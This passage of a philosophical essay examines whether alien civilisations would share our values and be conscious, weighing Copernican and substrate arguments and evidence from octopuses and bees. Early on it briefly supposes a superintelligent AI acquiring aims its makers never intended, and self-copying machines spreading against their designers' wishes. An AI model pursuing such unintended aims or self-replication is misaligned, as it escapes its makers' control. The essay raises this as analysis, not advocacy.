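Much of this reasoning applies only to creatures whose ancestors reproduced and competed. Hunger, disgust at infection, love of offspring and attraction to clever mates evolved because they helped genes spread, and a designed mind need not have any of them. Todd and Miller confine their predictions to the original, naturally evolved forms of alien intelligence, and accept that engineered minds may not follow the pathways they describe. Darwin's argument has the same limit, because it concerns social animals that became intelligent.

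The arithmetic of repeated games applies more generally, to any players that have something to gain or lose and a sufficient chance of meeting again. However, a designed mind's gains and losses depend on what it wants, which depends on how its makers built or trained it, so the threat of permanent retaliation would not deter a machine that doesn't mind being cut off.

The last step of Riché's argument moves from evolved minds to designed ones. Even if every earlier competition narrowed the range of values held by the people who build the first superintelligent AI, the AI might not adopt those values. If it ended up with aims that nobody intended, the history of its makers' species would be a poor guide to what their civilisation did next.

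If machines did compete and mutate, as Kershenbaum expects, those that worked to copy themselves would become more common, whatever their designers had wanted. Hamilton's rule would apply to them too. Exact copies would have a relatedness (r) of 1, so a machine would sacrifice itself whenever its copies gained more than it lost.

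## Whether they would be conscious

A machine could sacrifice itself for its copies without feeling anything, and perhaps an animal could too. A creature is conscious, in the sense meant here, if there is something it is like to be that creature, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel put it. We might have good reason to think that extraterrestrials feel something and still have no idea what they feel, so whether they are conscious is a separate question from what their experience is like.

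### The Copernican argument

No theory of consciousness has general support, so we couldn't work out from an alien's anatomy whether it was conscious. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) try to answer the question without such a theory. They borrow from cosmology the principle that we should assume we have no privileged position in the universe unless we find evidence that we do.

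Schwitzgebel and Pober call a creature behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. For example, a species might avoid dangers well in advance, build devices that extract food from its surroundings, and coordinate distant individuals through flexible signals. The definition covers only what a creature does, so a creature could meet it without being conscious. Their standard is roughly the human level, which any species that built a radio telescope would presumably reach.

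If a thousand such species evolved and only humans were conscious, the other 999 would write poems and mourn their dead while feeling nothing. Schwitzgebel and Pober think this would make us implausibly lucky, and conclude that we should assume sophisticated aliens are conscious unless we have a particular reason for doubt. An inability to learn flexibly might be such a reason, as would the discovery that an alien was solid wood inside.

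One objection is that everyone is special in some way. Any sequence of five cards dealt from a deck had less than a one in 300 million chance of appearing. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that a royal flush still calls for an explanation in a way that a random hand doesn't. They think having ten fingers is more like the random hand, while consciousness is more like the royal flush because many philosophers regard it as the source of most or all value in life.

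Schwitzgebel and Pober do not extend this presumption of consciousness to machines built to imitate human signs of it. Viceroy butterflies, for example, evolved to look like toxic monarchs because predators avoid monarchs, so a viceroy's wing pattern is poor evidence that it is toxic. Similarly, a toy says "hello" because its makers expected a child to hear a greeting, not because it wants to greet anyone. Language models first learn by matching human text, which readers normally take as a sign of a conscious writer. Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude that humanlike text is not enough to show that a model feels anything, however capable it is. They don't conclude that it feels nothing, and they accept that the argument would not apply to models trained mainly through direct engagement with the world. Extraterrestrials who had never encountered humans could not have copied our behaviour, so this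 reason for doubt would not apply to them.

### A thousand species with different chemistries

Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in the draft *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, use the same principle to argue that consciousness does not require our substrate, the physical material and structure that realises a mind. They have three premises:

1. At least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species exist at some time in the observable universe.
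2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with different substrates are conscious.

It follows that consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

A thousand species would be one for every billion galaxies. Pober and Schwitzgebel consider this very cautious. They cite Snyder-Beattie and colleagues for a survey in which the median scientific estimate was more than one civilisation per galaxy. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded from the timing of evolutionary transitions that intelligent life is probably rare. *Beyond Mediocrity* (Balbi and Lingam, 2023) finds that we can learn little from our own existence even about how common life is, because the answer depends mostly on the prior we choose.

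The first premise is therefore uncertain, but we don't need it to ask whether the members of another civilisation would be conscious if one existed. The number of species matters more to the second premise, because a thousand separate origins are more likely than two to include an unusual chemistry.

Chemists have found plausible alternatives to the chemistry of life on Earth. Our proteins use a standard set of 20 amino acids, and a partial search found thousands of other sets that might work as well. Life in sulphuric acid, which occurs in the clouds of Venus, might make much more use of silicon. Researchers have induced a bacterial protein to join silicon to carbon. Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that silicon probably can't replace carbon as the backbone of large biological molecules.

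Pober and Schwitzgebel also consider whether all of these chemistries could support sophisticated behaviour. Such behaviour probably requires a large body, with billions of cells or the equivalent, and fast signals that change with experience. Some simple forms of life, such as life without membranes, might never form large bodies. But they see no reason why only our chemistry could supply suitable signals.

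The second premise is easy to accept partly because Pober and Schwitzgebel set a low standard for "substantially different". A species would meet it if its proteins used even one unfamiliar amino acid. Such a species could still have nerve cells very much like ours, and few people who think consciousness depends on biology would be troubled if it were conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel expect chemical differences to produce differences in cells and brains too, but they call this speculative.

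### Is our own consciousness a fair sample?

The third premise depends on the claim that if only a few species were conscious, we would be lucky to be one of them. But we could never have discovered that we had no experience, so an observer selection effect applies to our consciousness, as it does to our existence.

Balbi and Lingam, writing about life rather than consciousness, illustrate the problem with an urn of red and white balls. If someone draws one ball at random and it is white, you have some reason to think that many of the balls are white. Now suppose you sleep while someone draws ball after ball and wakes you only when a white one appears. You will see a white ball whether nearly all the balls are white or only one is, so seeing it gives you almost no evidence of how many are white.

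The difference can be large. Let *f* be the share of behaviourally sophisticated species that are conscious, and suppose that we start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. There is then a 2% chance that *f* is below 0.02, the level at which Pober and Schwitzgebel say we would be strikingly lucky. If we are like the ball drawn once, learning that we are conscious reduces that chance to

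0.02² = 0.0004

or 0.04%. If we are like the sleeper, it stays at 2%.

Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that we can define an observer by behaviour. We would then be comparing ourselves with every species that behaves as we do, including any that have no conscious experience. Such a species might publish the Copernican argument and appear to believe it sincerely, so stating the argument doesn't guarantee that one is conscious.

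This reply works only if we could have turned out to be one of the species without experience. It isn't clear what that would mean, since there would have been nobody for it to happen to. Schwitzgebel and Pober also ask us to imagine a neutral alien who sees humans as one sophisticated species among many. If that alien picked humans at random and somehow learned that they were conscious, it could reason as in the first version of the urn, but we didn't pick ourselves at random.

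Other ways of treating ourselves as typical favour the opposite conclusion. Suppose there are a thousand species, including ours, with equal populations, and you reason as if you were a random conscious individual. Your chance of being human is 1 if only humans are conscious, but 1 in 1,000 if all the species are. Being human would then favour the view that no other species is conscious by 1,000 to 1. The self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, would exactly cancel this effect. In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki (2021) finds that the strongest form of Copernican reasoning leads to a similar result, that yours is the only kind of mind, and calls such reasoning unstable when people adopt it uncritically.

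Schwitzgebel and Pober have a second reason that doesn't depend on luck. If some sophisticated species are conscious and others aren't, they expect the two groups to differ in some important ability. It would be odd if two species both planned, talked and remembered, but only one had any experience because their amino acids differed. I think this is the better argument, though it assumes that consciousness goes with abilities rather than with the mechanisms that produce them.

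### Does experience depend on biological detail?

Philosophers who think consciousness doesn't depend on what a brain is made of often imagine surgeons replacing your neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to signals exactly as the old neuron did. Your behaviour never changes, so you keep saying you feel the same. It would be strange if your experience had faded in the meantime, so it seems a silicon brain could be conscious.

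Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, denies that the chips could do exactly what neurons do. A chip might respond a millisecond late, for example, and small differences would add up as surgeons replaced more cells. Both behaviour and experience might then change, "first a little, then a lot". Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the way a brain processes information can't be separated from its metabolism. Nitric oxide, for instance, passes freely through cell membranes and affects processes inside neurons. An engineer might need something very like another neuron to copy all of that. Cao's conclusion is about how the brain works and leaves open whether consciousness depends on the same details.

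Pober and Schwitzgebel accept these criticisms of the thought experiment. They allow that humanlike consciousness may require something very close to a human brain, but they deny that all consciousness does. Sanford (2026), in the University of California, Riverside article *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*, compares this to flight, since a bat can fly even though it can't fly exactly as an eagle does.

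That is a good answer to the claim that nothing else could work exactly like a human brain, but it doesn't answer Godfrey-Smith's more positive proposal. He suggests that experience, even in animals very different from us, depends on two features of nervous systems: connections between individual cells, and rhythms of electrical activity that spread across large parts of the brain.

Godfrey-Smith's evidence includes an experiment in which fruit flies watched a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. The flies' brain activity usually matched the flicker of the large object. Researchers then activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the small object more attractive. The flies paid more attention to it, and a faster rhythm in their brains synchronised with its flicker. The experiment links the rhythm to attention, but it doesn't show that flies have experiences.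 The philosopher Ned Block has asked Godfrey-Smith why flickering electric lights don't obviously affect human experience if these rhythms matter so much.

Block distinguishes a role from whatever performs it. Blood, for example, has the role of carrying oxygen. In humans an iron compound does this and makes blood red, while in octopuses a copper compound does it and makes blood blue. Consciousness might be like carrying oxygen, which any working substitute would also do, or like redness, which a working substitute might lack. Block thinks the machinery that matters for consciousness could be the brain's constant switching between electrical signals within cells and chemical signals between them, but he calls this speculation. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about his paper, objects that nobody has explained why consciousness would need such machinery.

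On the podcast Mindscape, Block said that we can judge whether an alien is conscious only by extrapolating from ourselves. We could extrapolate from the computations our brains perform or from the processes that carry them out, and he gives each a 50% chance of being the right basis. He thinks the materials could differ from ours, since neurons with different ions might work by similar mechanisms. Godfrey-Smith likewise thinks even an artificial system might be conscious if it had something physically like the brain's large-scale activity. Both views therefore allow for conscious aliens with unfamiliar chemistry.

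In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel separates two claims that tie consciousness to biology. The first is that only biological machinery can produce the abilities consciousness requires. This gives no reason to doubt that aliens who already have those abilities are conscious. The second is that a creature could have all those abilities and still feel nothing, because its small-scale processes were of the wrong kind. Schwitzgebel replies that consciousness would then have no important psychological role. He can't rule out the second claim, but he thinks its supporters need to explain why it would be true.

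The disagreement would matter most for a civilisation of insect-like colonies in which each colony thought and planned as a unit. The Copernican argument would support thinking the colonies conscious, because they would pursue goals, communicate and cooperate. Godfrey-Smith's proposal gives much less reason to think so, since insects that exchange dances and scents don't share an electrical rhythm. The individual insects might still be conscious even if the colony wasn't.

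### Did consciousness evolve more than once on Earth?

Some biologists think that consciousness evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. If so, consciousness might be a common result of evolution.

In *The Ancient Origins of Consciousness* (2016), Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt look for evidence of consciousness in brains that map the surroundings in detail, and in behaviour that suggests feelings, such as weighing a reward against a harm. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for a demanding kind of learning, in which an animal learns the significance of a new combination of sights, sounds or actions, then builds on that to learn more. Ginsburg and Jablonka think this requires so much coordination within the brain that an animal capable of it is probably conscious.

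Experiments have found some of these signs in animals only distantly related to us. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook reported that octopuses avoided a chamber they had previously liked if they had spent time there after an injection of dilute acid. Injured octopuses also came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, but uninjured ones did not. In a 2022 study, bumblebees generally avoided uncomfortably hot feeders, but used them more when the cooler feeders contained weaker sugar water. A simple reflex would not explain this trade-off, because the bees told the feeders apart by colours they had learned.

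These results are what we would expect if the animals felt pain, but they aren't proof. Programmers could build a robot that also weighed damage against reward, without supposing that it felt anything. The octopus results are harder to dismiss than a robot's behaviour because nobody designed octopuses to act as if they were in pain.

The number of separate origins is also uncertain. The three groups inherited neurons and synapses from a common ancestor, and may have inherited some faint form of experience too. Godfrey-Smith thinks consciousness probably developed gradually, with no sharp line between animals that have it and animals that don't. If he is right, the number of origins depends partly on how much experience we require to call an animal conscious.

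Three separate origins would still be good evidence that consciousness doesn't require a vertebrate brain, but little evidence about minds without neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a related argument, that evolution probably produces the same mental state in different physical forms because unrelated animals adapt to similar problems. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, whom Cao cites, reply that people often compare mental states loosely and brains strictly. An octopus and a human may both feel pain, loosely described, but at that level of detail their brains also have much in common. A description detailed enough to show how their brains differ may show that their pains differ too.

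Dornhaus concludes that we can't say how likely extraterrestrials are to be conscious. Researchers usually test animals for self-awareness or memory of particular events, and neither covers everything people mean by consciousness. Nobody has a test that shows how a conscious animal differs from an equally intelligent one that isn't conscious, so nobody knows what makes consciousness evolve. It could be a side effect, like the redness of blood, although evolutionary biologists argue that if humans have it, it must be useful.

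Dornhaus and the supporters of the Copernican argument disagree less than they seem to. She denies that biology can supply a probability, while they propose what to assume until someone has a better theory. If a spacecraft landed, their assumption would be a sensible guide to treating the crew, because we could do great harm by wrongly supposing that the crew felt nothing. This risk is a good reason to be careful, but it isn't evidence that the crew are conscious.

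### Would their experience resemble ours?

Even two humans who behave alike may have different experiences. Block gives the example of two inherited conditions that each cause red–green colour blindness. People normally have one pigment in the cells that respond most to red light and another in the cells that respond most to green. In one condition, both kinds of cell contain the red cells' usual pigment, and in the other, both contain the green cells' usual pigment. Someone with both conditions would have the two pigments swapped, so might see red as other people see green. Such people probably exist, and they would call tomatoes red like everyone else. If we can't detect a difference like this between two humans through ordinary conversation, we are unlikely to detect one between ourselves and extraterrestrials that way.

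Talking with aliens could teach us more about how their experiences relate to one another. People agree that orange looks more like red than like blue, and an alien could make similar comparisons between the things it senses. If its judgements followed the same pattern as ours, its experiences would share a structure with ours, although they could still feel different. Even the pattern might be unfamiliar if the alien found its way by smell or sensed electric fields.

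Some broader features of our experience may be more widespread. Godfrey-Smith describes human experience at any moment as a whole in which some things have our attention, others stay in the background, and mood and energy affect everything. He thinks nervous systems like ours would naturally produce this, because many influences act on the same large-scale activity. An intelligent creature whose arms were more independent than an octopus's might not have such a unified experience. It could attend to several tasks at once, or its body might contain several centres of experience.

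Aliens might also have something other than consciousness that matters just as much to them. The philosopher Geoffrey Lee has raised this possibility, and Schwitzgebel and Pober say they could widen their principle to include it. Such beings might honestly tell us that they don't have what we call experience, and still have lives that could go well or badly for them.
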